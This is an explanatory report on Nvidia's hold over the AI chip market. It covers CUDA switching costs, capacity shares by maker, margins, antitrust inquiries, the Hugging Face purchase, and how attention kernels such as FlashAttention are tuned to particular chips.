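# Nvidia's dominance in AI chips, software optimisation and the effect of efficiency gains on GPU demand

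## AI chips, the software that runs them and the firms that sell them

Nvidia is an American company that designs computer chips. Its chips supply about three-fifths of all artificial intelligence (AI) computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The company began with graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw images for video games by doing many small calculations at once. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, use the same kind of arithmetic. Nvidia also makes CUDA, a proprietary platform for programming its GPUs, and much AI software depends on it.

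An accelerator is any chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. GPUs are the most common kind, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is the main alternative. "High-end GPU" means a data-centre processor of the current or previous generation, such as Nvidia's B200 or GB300. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and AI companies buy hundreds of thousands of them.

### What the chips compute

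An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running text through the model, measuring how badly it predicted what came next, working out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusting all the weights slightly. Inference means running the finished model for users. Developers count and price this use in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word or part of a word.

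Training and inference both consist mainly of matrix multiplication. The model represents a token as a row of numbers *x*, and each layer multiplies that row by a grid of weights *W*, so that every output is a sum of products: *y*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*W*ᵢⱼ. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the design behind most language models, as a sequence of such multiplications with steps in between that take less computation. A model that uses all *N* of its weights for every token needs about 2*N* operations per token in inference, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training takes about 6*N*, because calculating the corrections to the weights takes roughly twice as many operations as making the prediction.

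The chip must also move the model's weights from the memory beside the processor to the circuits that multiply them. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from memory and performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes to produce one token for one user. That takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.07 milliseconds, so the multiplying circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

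Operators get round this by serving many users together, since the weights can be read once for the whole batch. On these figures, the batch would have to reach about 300 tokens before arithmetic became the limit, though the actual number may be higher or lower because each user's conversation also takes up memory. Training handles thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic is usually the limit there.

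A chip can become considerably better at inference without calculating much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that capacity for agentic inference, the long multi-step runs of AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reducing the data that software moves can save as much as reducing the calculations it does.

### From a line of code to the chip

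Suppose a researcher writes the Python code `y = x @ W` to multiply two matrices. The line calls a framework, a toolkit for building neural networks. The leading frameworks are PyTorch, which came out of Meta, and JAX, from Google. The framework checks which chip holds the matrices and what number format they are in, then passes the job to code for that chip.

Before that, a compiler may examine a longer stretch of the model and merge neighbouring operations. If an operation is followed by two more that add a constant and set negative values to zero, the merged code does all three while the numbers are still on the chip, which saves two round trips to memory.

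The framework usually calls a library, a collection of ready-made routines, to do the multiplication. Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, cuBLAS, contains many versions of this multiplication for different matrix shapes and chip generations, and selects one that should run fast. Each version is a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator. A typical matrix kernel divides the result into tiles. For each tile, it copies the matching pieces of *x* and *W* into a small, fast memory on the chip, multiplies them and writes the finished tile back. The best tile size depends on how much fast memory the chip has and how its multiplying circuits work, so an excellent kernel for one chip can be mediocre on another. The last piece of software is the driver, which loads the kernel's machine code onto the chip, reserves memory and queues the work.

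CUDA takes in nearly everything from the library downwards:

- an extension of the C++ language in which programmers write kernels, and the compiler that turns those kernels into machine code
- libraries such as cuBLAS, cuDNN for neural-network operations and NCCL for passing data between chips
- tools for debugging and timing
- the runtime and driver software that put the work on the GPU

PyTorch and JAX sit above CUDA. Both are open source and both run on other makers' chips, where different software fills the lower layers.

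| Layer | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch |
| Model compiler | PyTorch's own, XLA | PyTorch's own, XLA | XLA |
| Library | cuBLAS, cuDNN (CUDA) | rocBLAS, MIOpen (ROCm) | Mostly none; XLA generates the code |
| Language for kernels | CUDA C++, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA | ROCm | Google's TPU runtime |

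Most AI researchers work with the software in the top row and rarely write a kernel. A buyer who leaves Nvidia can keep much of their code, but has to replace the layers beneath it and retrain the people who maintain them. The argument about CUDA depends on this one-off switching cost.

### Three kinds of seller

Nvidia and AMD, its nearest American rival in GPUs, sell chips to any buyer that export rules allow. The cloud companies Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, called TPUs and Trainium respectively, mainly for their own data centres, and rent out time on them. Google designs the TPU's architecture, while the chip company Broadcom handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Microsoft and Meta have much smaller chip programmes.

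The cloud companies are Nvidia's best customers as well as its rivals. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, puts their purchases at $60.1 billion in Nvidia's latest quarter, or 56% of its data-centre sales. Cloud companies are also starting to sell AI chips, as Nvidia does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that Google has started to sell TPU systems to outside companies, and that in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them.

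Chinese chipmakers form a third group, because United States export controls have kept many of Nvidia's best chips out of China and kept Chinese designers from using the best factories. Huawei leads, followed by firms such as Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's T-Head. Together they hold more than half of the Chinese market, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Their global share is much smaller. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

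### Each maker's share of computing capacity

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts chips in "H100-equivalents", because one new GPU can do the work of several old ones. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100s. The measure is based on published specifications and ignores memory speed and software quality, which matter a great deal for inference. Most of the estimates are also uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

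By this measure Nvidia had over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, though only about half of the chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A breakdown by maker takes some arithmetic. The quarterly table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* covers sales since 2022, but it overstates Amazon: Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a later cut in the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. Adding up the table to September 2025, with the Trainium2 rows scaled down in proportion, gives approximately:

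| Maker | Share of capacity sold, 2022 to September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 67% |
| Google | 18% |
| AMD | 6% |
| Amazon | 6% |
| Huawei | 4% |

The three-fifths share that Hindustan Times gave in November 2026 suggests that Nvidia's share has fallen since, but that figure and Epoch AI's may not count the same things. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between Broadcom's second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The older table has about 0.8 million for the third quarter of 2025, so TPU shipments grew roughly 2.5-fold in a year. That is about as fast as the whole market, where the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On those numbers, Google has kept pace with the market or gained a little, and has not yet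 taken a large share from Nvidia.

Contracts for future computing suggest a bigger change. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan's asset-management arm calculates that Nvidia GPUs make up only 39% of the computing infrastructure that leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported his figure in *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026) and compared it with Nvidia's 83% share of AI chip revenue in 2023 to 2025. The comparison is inexact because the 39% covers future orders from a few laboratories, while the 83% covers past revenue from all buyers.

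### Nvidia's latest quarter and what its margin means

Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that, up 110%. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, up from 73.4% a year before. It does not publish separate figures for training and inference (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so outsiders cannot tell from its accounts which of the two is driving sales.

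Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%, which means it charges about four times what they cost to produce. The markup on a single chip may be higher. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the production cost of a B200 at about $6,400 and cites a price of $30,000 to $40,000. Gross margin does not subtract research spending, which includes most of the pay of the engineers who write CUDA. But all of Nvidia's operating expenses came to $9.2 billion in the quarter, and the company kept 67% of its revenue after paying them.

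Few firms can charge four times their costs when buyers have a good substitute, and a standard result in economics makes the link exact. A firm that can produce as much as it likes earns the most profit when

(*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / *e*,

where *p* is the price, *c* the cost of making one more unit and *e* the price elasticity of demand for that firm's product, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If 0.748 stands in for the left-hand side, *e* comes out at about 1.3. Nvidia would then lose only about 1.3% of its unit sales by raising prices 1%. Customers who could easily move to AMD or Google would react far more strongly than that.

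However, Nvidia cannot produce as many chips as it likes. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When output cannot rise, the price rises until enough buyers drop out for orders to match supply. Even a chipmaker whose customers were free to switch could earn a very high margin while such a shortage lasted.

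Scarcity may not fully explain Nvidia's margin. Broadcom has TPUs made at the same factories during the same shortage, yet Epoch AI assumes in its model that Broadcom earns a gross margin of only 50% to 65% on them. This is weak evidence, because the range is an assumption, Google does much of the design work itself, and a single very large customer can bargain hard. Even if part of Nvidia's margin reflects a lack of substitutes, the accounts do not separate the effects of CUDA, faster chips and better networking between them.

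### Total demand and Nvidia's share

The amount of computing capacity Nvidia sells depends on total demand for AI chips and Nvidia's share of that demand. CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, may protect that share by keeping buyers on Nvidia when other chips would meet their needs. Efficiency gains affect total demand. If a new method halves the computing a model needs to give the same answer, on any maker's chip, AI companies might buy fewer chips, or they might run so much more AI that they buy more.

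Nvidia's sales could grow even as its market share fell. If demand for new computing capacity grew 2.5-fold in a year, as it has recently, and Nvidia's share of those sales dropped from 66% to 50%, Nvidia would still sell about 1.9 times as much capacity as the year before. Its share would have to fall to about 26% before its sales stopped growing. Conversely, CUDA might keep every customer on Nvidia's chips while efficiency gains reduced the number of GPUs those customers needed.

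Some software affects both the size of the AI chip market and Nvidia's share of it. A faster kernel that runs only on Nvidia GPUs reduces the computing needed for each token and gives buyers a reason to stay with Nvidia. If Nvidia's sales then rise, the sales figures alone don't show how much of the increase came from a larger market and how much from a larger share.

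## How CUDA keeps buyers on Nvidia chips

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007. Until then, scientists who wanted to use a GPU for general arithmetic had to express the problem as graphics. They stored the numbers as the colours of an image, wrote the calculation as a shading effect and read the answer from the resulting image. CUDA let them write something close to ordinary C instead. Nvidia made it work on gaming cards as well as professional ones, so a graduate student could learn it on hardware that cost a few hundred dollars.

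Physicists and engineers adopted CUDA early, and machine-learning researchers followed. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford University trained neural networks on GPUs up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, with a network trained on two gaming cards in under a week. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky published the CUDA code he had written for the network, and other laboratories built on it.

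Nvidia then took over much of this work. It already had the matrix library cuBLAS, and in 2014 it added cuDNN, which its engineers found sped up Caffe, a popular framework of the time, by 36%. NCCL, for traffic between chips, came soon after. Developers of the big frameworks could call these libraries instead of writing most of the kernels themselves, so TensorFlow (2015) and PyTorch (2017) ran first and best on Nvidia GPUs. By the time AI companies had billions to spend, most of the engineers they could hire had trained on CUDA.

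### Why software gathered on one platform

Users attract software and software attracts users. Economists call this an indirect network effect, and a small calculation shows how strong it can be. Suppose a fast new routine costs *F* dollars to write and is worth *v* dollars to the owner of each chip that runs it. If *n* chips can run it, the routine is worth writing when

*n* × *v* > *F*.

In an invented example, *v* is $2, Nvidia has a million chips in use and a rival has 50,000. A routine is then worth writing for Nvidia's chips if it costs less than $2 million, but for the rival's only if it costs less than $100,000. A routine that costs $500,000 therefore gets written only for Nvidia's chips. The next buyer sees that Nvidia has more software and chooses its chips, which raises Nvidia's *n* again. Much AI software is free, so its developers aren't counting revenue, but they too tend to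 write for the chips they use and fix the bugs that most users report.

In this example, the rival's chip may be just as good as Nvidia's, but it has too few owners. A company that runs a million of its own chips avoids this problem because it can pay for the routine itself and recover the cost from its own savings. Google could develop the TPU this way with hardly any outside programmers.

### OpenCL and early ROCm

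The most serious early alternative to CUDA was OpenCL, an open standard that Apple proposed and the industry group Khronos published in 2008. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all supported it, so a programmer could in principle write a kernel once and run it on any of their chips.

An OpenCL kernel would run everywhere, but programmers who cared about speed still had to tune it for each chip. People who owned Nvidia cards also gained little from OpenCL, because CUDA needed less set-up code and had better libraries. Nvidia could support a new hardware feature in CUDA on the day it shipped the chip, while changes to OpenCL had to go through a committee of competitors. No company had much reason to pay for an OpenCL equivalent of cuDNN, since Nvidia had the original and AMD was short of money.

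AMD's platform, ROCm, came out in 2016, the year after AMD lost $660 million. Its programming language, HIP, copies most of CUDA's functions under new names, and AMD supplied a tool that converts CUDA source code automatically. Translating code was therefore already fairly easy a decade ago. ROCm was hard to adopt because it ran only on Linux and on a short list of cards, and AMD dropped support for some of them after a few years. A student with an AMD gaming card often couldn't use ROCm.

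Nvidia also benefited from its compiler's ability to include an intermediate code, PTX, in a finished program. The driver turns PTX into machine code for whichever Nvidia GPU is installed, including models that didn't exist when the program was written. Developers using ROCm had to compile separately for each family of AMD chips. PyTorch's developers didn't offer a ready-made AMD version until 2021, when developers had already been using CUDA for 14 years.

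### What a firm has to redo

Most of the work of leaving Nvidia today is in the software and workflows beneath and around the code that defines a firm's models. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* cites the millions of lines of company code and established workflows that make switching slow and expensive.

Before a firm can switch away from Nvidia chips, its engineers have to rewrite, or at least retune, the kernels it wrote itself. These are often the kernels that matter most, because a firm writes its own only where the standard library is too slow.

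Engineers then have to check that the model still gives the same answers. Computers round numbers, and the order of additions changes the rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves 256. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Chips usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which reduces these differences but doesn't remove them. Two chips that divide the same multiplication into different tiles will produce slightly different results, and engineers must find out whether each difference is harmless rounding or a bug that will later ruin a training run. Coding agents can now write much of the new code, but Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software startup to Nvidia, told reporters that "verification is the biggest bottleneck".

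Large models run on many chips at once, so a firm switching from Nvidia also has to replace NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, and rework how it splits the model, because a division that suits one network of chips can overload another. For inference, it needs new or adapted serving software, which groups users' requests into batches and decides whose data stays in memory. Engineers also have to interpret the error codes when a job on thousands of chips stops. Those with ten years of experience on Nvidia systems recognise many of the likely faults, but they would have to learn the faults of a new chip from scratch.

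As an illustration, twenty engineers at $400,000 a year each would cost $16 million over two years, and $4 million for chips to test on would bring the total to $20 million. A firm with simple needs could pay far less.

Amazon once identified CUDA in internal documents as a major roadblock to the adoption of its in-house AI chips, according to The Next Web. This is good evidence because Amazon had no interest in flattering Nvidia, and because it owned both the chips and the cloud service and could set the price as low as it liked. But the evidence is old, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon has since deployed well over a million Trainium2 chips, so CUDA didn't keep every buyer from using them.

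### When switching pays

Let *S* be what a firm plans to spend on Nvidia chips over the period it is considering, *s* the fraction it would save by using another maker's chips for the same work, and *C* the switching cost. The firm should move when

*s* × *S* > *C*.

The saving has to be measured for the same amount of work. A chip that costs 40% less but runs the firm's software 20% slower saves only 25%, because the firm needs 1.25 times as many chips at 0.6 times the price. If switching costs $20 million, the break-even level of spending is $80 million ($20 million ÷ 0.25).

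| Planned spending on Nvidia chips | Saving at 25% | Saving minus switching cost | Saving rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $10 million | −$10 million | 50% |
| $80 million | $20 million | 0 | 25% |
| $8 billion | $2 billion | +$1.98 billion | 0.25% |

The firm planning to spend $40 million should stay with Nvidia, and the one planning to spend $8 billion should switch. The last column also roughly measures Nvidia's pricing power. Nvidia could charge the small firm up to twice the rival's price for the same work before the firm had a reason to leave. The switching cost lets Nvidia charge the large firm almost no premium.

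The gap is so wide that most real-world complications don't close it. A large firm has more software to convert, but even if its switching cost were $200 million, break-even would be $800 million. In the original example, if there is an even chance that the project fails and the money is lost, break-even doubles to $160 million. A large firm can also move only part of its spending. Shifting 1% of $8 billion is enough to recover the $20 million, and the firm can then move whichever other jobs suit the new chip, or use the threat of doing so to get a better price from Nvidia.

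So lock-in is strongest for small buyers, while most of the money comes from large ones. In a hypothetical market where 100 firms each spend $40 million and five each spend $8 billion, the rule implies that the 100 smaller firms are stuck with Nvidia, but the five that could switch account for 91% of the spending. In Nvidia's actual market, by Tunguz's count, the big cloud companies accounted for 56% of its data-centre sales in the latest quarter.

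That 56% overstates how much could move off Nvidia chips. Cloud companies buy many of their GPUs to rent out, and which chip a tenant rents depends on the tenant's software. Amazon was plainly willing to move its customers off Nvidia, but its documents described customers who found the move difficult. A thousand small tenants, each with $2 million of rentals and code written for CUDA, can keep $2 billion of a cloud company's purchases on Nvidia chips. Customers who pay for answers from a hosted model don't run their own code on the chip, so the company that hosts the model can convert its software once for all of them.

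### Networking, complete racks and supply

Nvidia would still have other advantages if CUDA ran perfectly on every chip. One is the connection between its chips. When a model is too big for one GPU, operators split each layer's weights across several, and each chip computes part of the result. The chips must then exchange these partial results before the next layer can begin. A model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer does this 160 times for each token, and the multiplying circuits sit idle during each exchange.

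Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack, about nine times what its network card can send to other racks. Nvidia acquired much of its technology for linking racks when it bought Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, in 2020. It sells the rack as one machine, with processors, switches and cooling that it has already tested together, which spares the customer months of work. Some of this overlaps with CUDA, since Nvidia tunes NCCL, its software library for communication between GPUs, for NVLink.

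Nvidia also keeps buyers through secured supply, which doesn't depend on CUDA. It orders factory capacity and high-bandwidth memory far ahead and in huge quantities. A buyer that has converted all its software and prefers another maker's chip on price may still buy from Nvidia because the other maker can't deliver until next year.

People in the industry disagree about how much Nvidia's position depends on CUDA. The Next Web calls it the company's real moat, more important than the chips. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) likewise describes Nvidia's moat as historically its software and its large community of developers. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a Korean chip startup, counters that CUDA "is no longer a factor" in inference. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a company that serves a handful of models to millions of people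 has relatively few kernels to convert and saves money on every token afterwards. A research group tries new ideas every week and may need any part of CUDA at short notice.

The size of the buyer probably matters as much as the kind of work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all become TPU customers, according to Shan and colleagues, which is what the switching rule predicts for firms that spend billions. If such firms keep buying Nvidia GPUs, the main reason is more likely to be performance, networking or supply than the cost of rewriting software. For a firm with a $40 million budget, CUDA may well be the whole explanation. Both cases apply to cloud companies, because some of their demand comes from small tenants.

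CUDA also needs upkeep. PyTorch maintainers and Nvidia customers told Shan and colleagues that simple requests, such as a driver feature for PyTorch, had spent three months in Nvidia's internal legal review. Shan and colleagues rate Nvidia as slower than AMD, Google and Amazon to act on outside suggestions. Such delays won't drive away anyone with years of CUDA code, but they give the maintainers of shared software a reason to work more closely with Nvidia's rivals.

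### Licence terms and competition inquiries

Some of the barrier is contractual. In 2021 Nvidia added a term to CUDA's licence that bars users from reverse-engineering the output of its tools in order to translate it for another maker's chips. This restricts translation layers, which let a compiled CUDA program run unchanged on, say, an AMD GPU. A firm that owns its source code can still rewrite it, or convert it with a tool like AMD's, and compile it for another chip. The term therefore matters most to customers who bought their software from someone else and don't have the source code.

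The term may be easier to enforce in some countries than in others. European Union law lets programmers decompile software in some circumstances to make other programs work with it, and it overrides contracts that forbid this. In the United States, the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Google's copying of function names and structure from Java was fair use. That is reassuring for anyone who imitates CUDA's functions, as AMD does, but the ruling was about copyright, and a contract can forbid things that copyright allows.

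Another licence term, in force since 2017, rules out most data-centre use of the drivers for Nvidia's gaming cards, so cloud companies generally can't buy these cheaper cards instead of its data-centre chips.

Competition authorities in several places have examined Nvidia's conduct, and the French inquiry is the one most closely related to CUDA. French officials raided the company's local offices in September 2023. In a 2024 study of generative AI, the French competition authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA. Its head of investigations, Umberto Berkani, said in July 2026 that the inquiry was near its end but gave no date for a ruling, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

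The European Commission has dealt with Nvidia mainly by reviewing its purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs among computing jobs. It cleared the deal without conditions in December 2024. At the time, Commission officials were also asking the company's customers whether Nvidia bundled its products, but they had not opened a formal case.

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since Joe Biden's presidency. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the inquiry covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other firms and its sales methods, including whether it pressured buyers. In *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, the Chinese journalist 鲍 relays a more specific question from Reuters about whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. During a shortage,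 a promise of extra chips can be worth more to a customer than a discount. If Nvidia did this, it was using its control of supply, and CUDA had little to do with it.

Nvidia licensed technology and hired leading executives from Groq, a startup that designs inference chips, for $20 billion instead of buying the company, and the Justice Department is examining whether it chose that structure to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, 2026). Nvidia also helps finance smaller cloud companies that buy its GPUs, which LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) describes as a further antitrust risk. The department's reviews were still under way in late November (Reuters, *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement*, 2026). Such inquiries often take years and don't necessarily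 lead to a lawsuit.

China's antitrust case against Nvidia concerns its purchase of Mellanox, which the Chinese market regulator approved in 2020 on seven conditions. The regulator published five, which cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information, and kept two confidential, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal*. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law, and it continued its investigation. A US lawmaker alleges that Nvidia won China's approval by agreeing to keep critical technology outside the United States, Stan (2026) reports in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*. Because two conditions are secret, outsiders can't tell from the published decision whether the allegation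 is true.

If one of these cases led to a ban on tying chips to networking equipment, Nvidia's customers could more easily buy another company's switches, but a firm with CUDA code would still face the $20 million bill. To lower that bill, an authority would have to act on the software itself, for example by striking down the restriction on translation.

### The purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish AI models and data, and maintains widely used open-source libraries for running those models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September 2026. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

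Huang promised that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it, and that the platform would keep supporting other companies' accelerators. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would still let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals.

Nvidia could keep Huang's promise and still gain an advantage. Small firms typically download a model and run it with the code that comes with it. If new models worked well on Nvidia GPUs on the day of release and on AMD's two months later, small firms would have one more reason to buy Nvidia chips, even though nobody had required them to. Large AI companies would be less affected, since they have engineers to tune models themselves.

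Nvidia could push this only so far, because Hugging Face's main libraries are open source. AMD, Google or anyone else can improve the support for their own chips, or copy the code and maintain a separate version, though it would be much harder to build a user base to match the site's 18 million.

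## How software optimisation comes to fit one maker's chips

Code that runs correctly on a chip often runs slowly until engineers tune it. After tuning, the same model on the same chip can produce several times as many tokens per second. Much of this tuning relies on details of one chip, so it mostly benefits whoever owns that chip.

### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, combined the limits set by arithmetic and by memory in one formula. Divide the number of operations a program performs by the number of bytes it moves to and from main memory. Then

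attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

On a graph, attainable speed rises with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak arithmetic rate, then stays flat. The limit on speed changes from memory to arithmetic at the bend, which is called the ridge point.

Nvidia lists its 72-GPU GB300 system at 1,080,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, with 576 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Each GPU therefore has 15,000 trillion operations and 8 terabytes a second, so the ridge point is 1,875 operations per byte. Suppose one of these GPUs runs a model with 70 billion 4-bit weights, which take up 35 gigabytes. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, and the GPU reads the weights once for the whole batch, so a batch of *B* tokens gives 4 × *B* operations per byte.

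| Tokens in batch | Operations per byte | Share of peak arithmetic rate | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2% | 230 |
| 64 | 256 | 14% | 14,600 |
| 469 | 1,876 | 100% | 107,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 100% | 107,000 |

Serving software that groups requests well can therefore multiply a chip's output, though real systems fall short of these figures.

Most programs run well below the roofline. Williams and colleagues drew "ceilings" under it, each of which a program can exceed only with a particular optimisation. One of their examples was an AMD Opteron processor with a peak of 17.6 billion operations a second. Code with the wrong mix of additions and multiplications could reach at most 8.8 billion, and code that also failed to use the chip's parallel instructions could reach only 2.2 billion, an eighth of the peak. Another chip has different ceilings, so its programmers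 need different optimisations.

New chips often make the peak harder to reach. Between the B200 and the B300, Nvidia raised the 4-bit rate from 10,000 to 15,000 trillion operations a second but left memory bandwidth at 8 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. This raised the ridge point from 1,250 to 1,875 operations per byte. A program that just reached the B200's peak would run no faster on the B300 until someone reduced its memory traffic or enlarged its batches.

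### FlashAttention

Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token in a text to the others. For a text of *N* tokens, the chip computes an *N* × *N* grid of scores. It then applies softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row. The chip uses the results as weights in an average. A text of 10,000 tokens has 100 million scores, and a model repeats the calculation many times in every layer.

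Standard code used to write the whole grid to main memory, read it back for the softmax, write out the weights and read those back too. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided these trips by splitting the grid into tiles small enough for the fast memory on the chip. Softmax seems to rule this out, because it needs the total of a whole row. Their kernel gets round the problem by keeping the largest score so far, *m*, and a running sum, *ℓ*, and correcting both as each tile arrives:

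*m*′ = max(*m*, largest new score)

*ℓ*′ = e^(*m* − *m*′) × *ℓ* + Σ e^(new score − *m*′)

If the first tile holds the scores 2 and 4, then *m* is 4 and *ℓ* is e⁻² + 1, or 1.135. If the next tile holds a 6, the kernel multiplies the old sum by e⁻² and adds 1. The result, 1.154, is the same sum it would get from all three scores at once.

Dao and colleagues tested the kernel with the language model GPT-2 on an A100, Nvidia's 2020 chip. The kernel did 13% more arithmetic, because it recalculated some values instead of storing them, but it cut memory traffic for attention from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. They wrote it in CUDA, but the idea suits any chip with a small fast memory and a large slow one, including AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

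Later versions of FlashAttention depend much more on particular Nvidia chips. FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the peak rate of the H100, which belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Hopper chips have separate units for fetching data and multiplying matrices, and both can work in the background. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) uses this by having some threads only fetch data while others only calculate.

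The exponentials in the softmax also slowed the calculation. The H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit matrix operations a second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, so in a typical case the exponentials take half as long as the multiplications. Shah and colleagues made two groups of threads take turns, one computing exponentials while the other used the matrix units. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 trillion operations a second to between 620 and 640 trillion. The best result for the whole kernel was 740 trillion, or 75% of peak, and the conference version of *FlashAttention-3* reached 840 trillion, or 85%.

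That kernel doesn't run on the B200, Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chip. Nvidia had more than doubled the rate of matrix arithmetic but not the number of exponentials each processor on the chip could compute per clock cycle. For a typical tile, the exponentials now took as long as the multiplications, 1,024 cycles each. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) moved 10% to 25% of the exponentials to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which approximate them with a polynomial. It also skipped the correction to the running totals unless the largest score had risen a lot. It reduced data movement with two new Blackwell features: a separate memory for the output of the matrix units, and a mode in which two groups of threads share one multiplication. The new kernel reached 1,613 trillion operations a second, 71% of peak.

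FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as the version of Nvidia's cuDNN library that its developers compared it with. Nvidia then worked with them to put many of the techniques into cuDNN, and newer releases of the library perform about as well as FlashAttention-4. Firms that use cuDNN could get the gain by installing an update.

Software can be optimised for only some of one maker's chips, even within a single generation. Nvidia's Blackwell gaming cards and Blackwell data-centre chips feed their matrix units differently, and *MpFA* (2026) points out that attention kernels for the gaming cards can't make full use of the data-centre chips. Nvidia's customers also need new kernels for each new generation, which in principle gives rivals an opening. But Nvidia's own engineers helped write both FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, as did engineers at Meta and universities, and AMD has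 had fewer people doing this work for its chips.

### Comparable kernels on AMD chips and TPUs

AMD's MI355X has slightly better specifications than Nvidia's B200, with a higher 16-bit rate (2,500 trillion operations a second against 2,200 trillion), the same memory bandwidth and 60% more memory. Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *HipKittens* that the chip's software often failed to use this advantage. A handful of experts wrote AMD's fastest kernels in raw assembly, the lowest-level code a programmer can write, and could not cover every operation that models need. For one common attention calculation in training, AMD's own library reached 30% of the best speed Hu and colleagues achieved on the chip, and PyTorch reached 24%.

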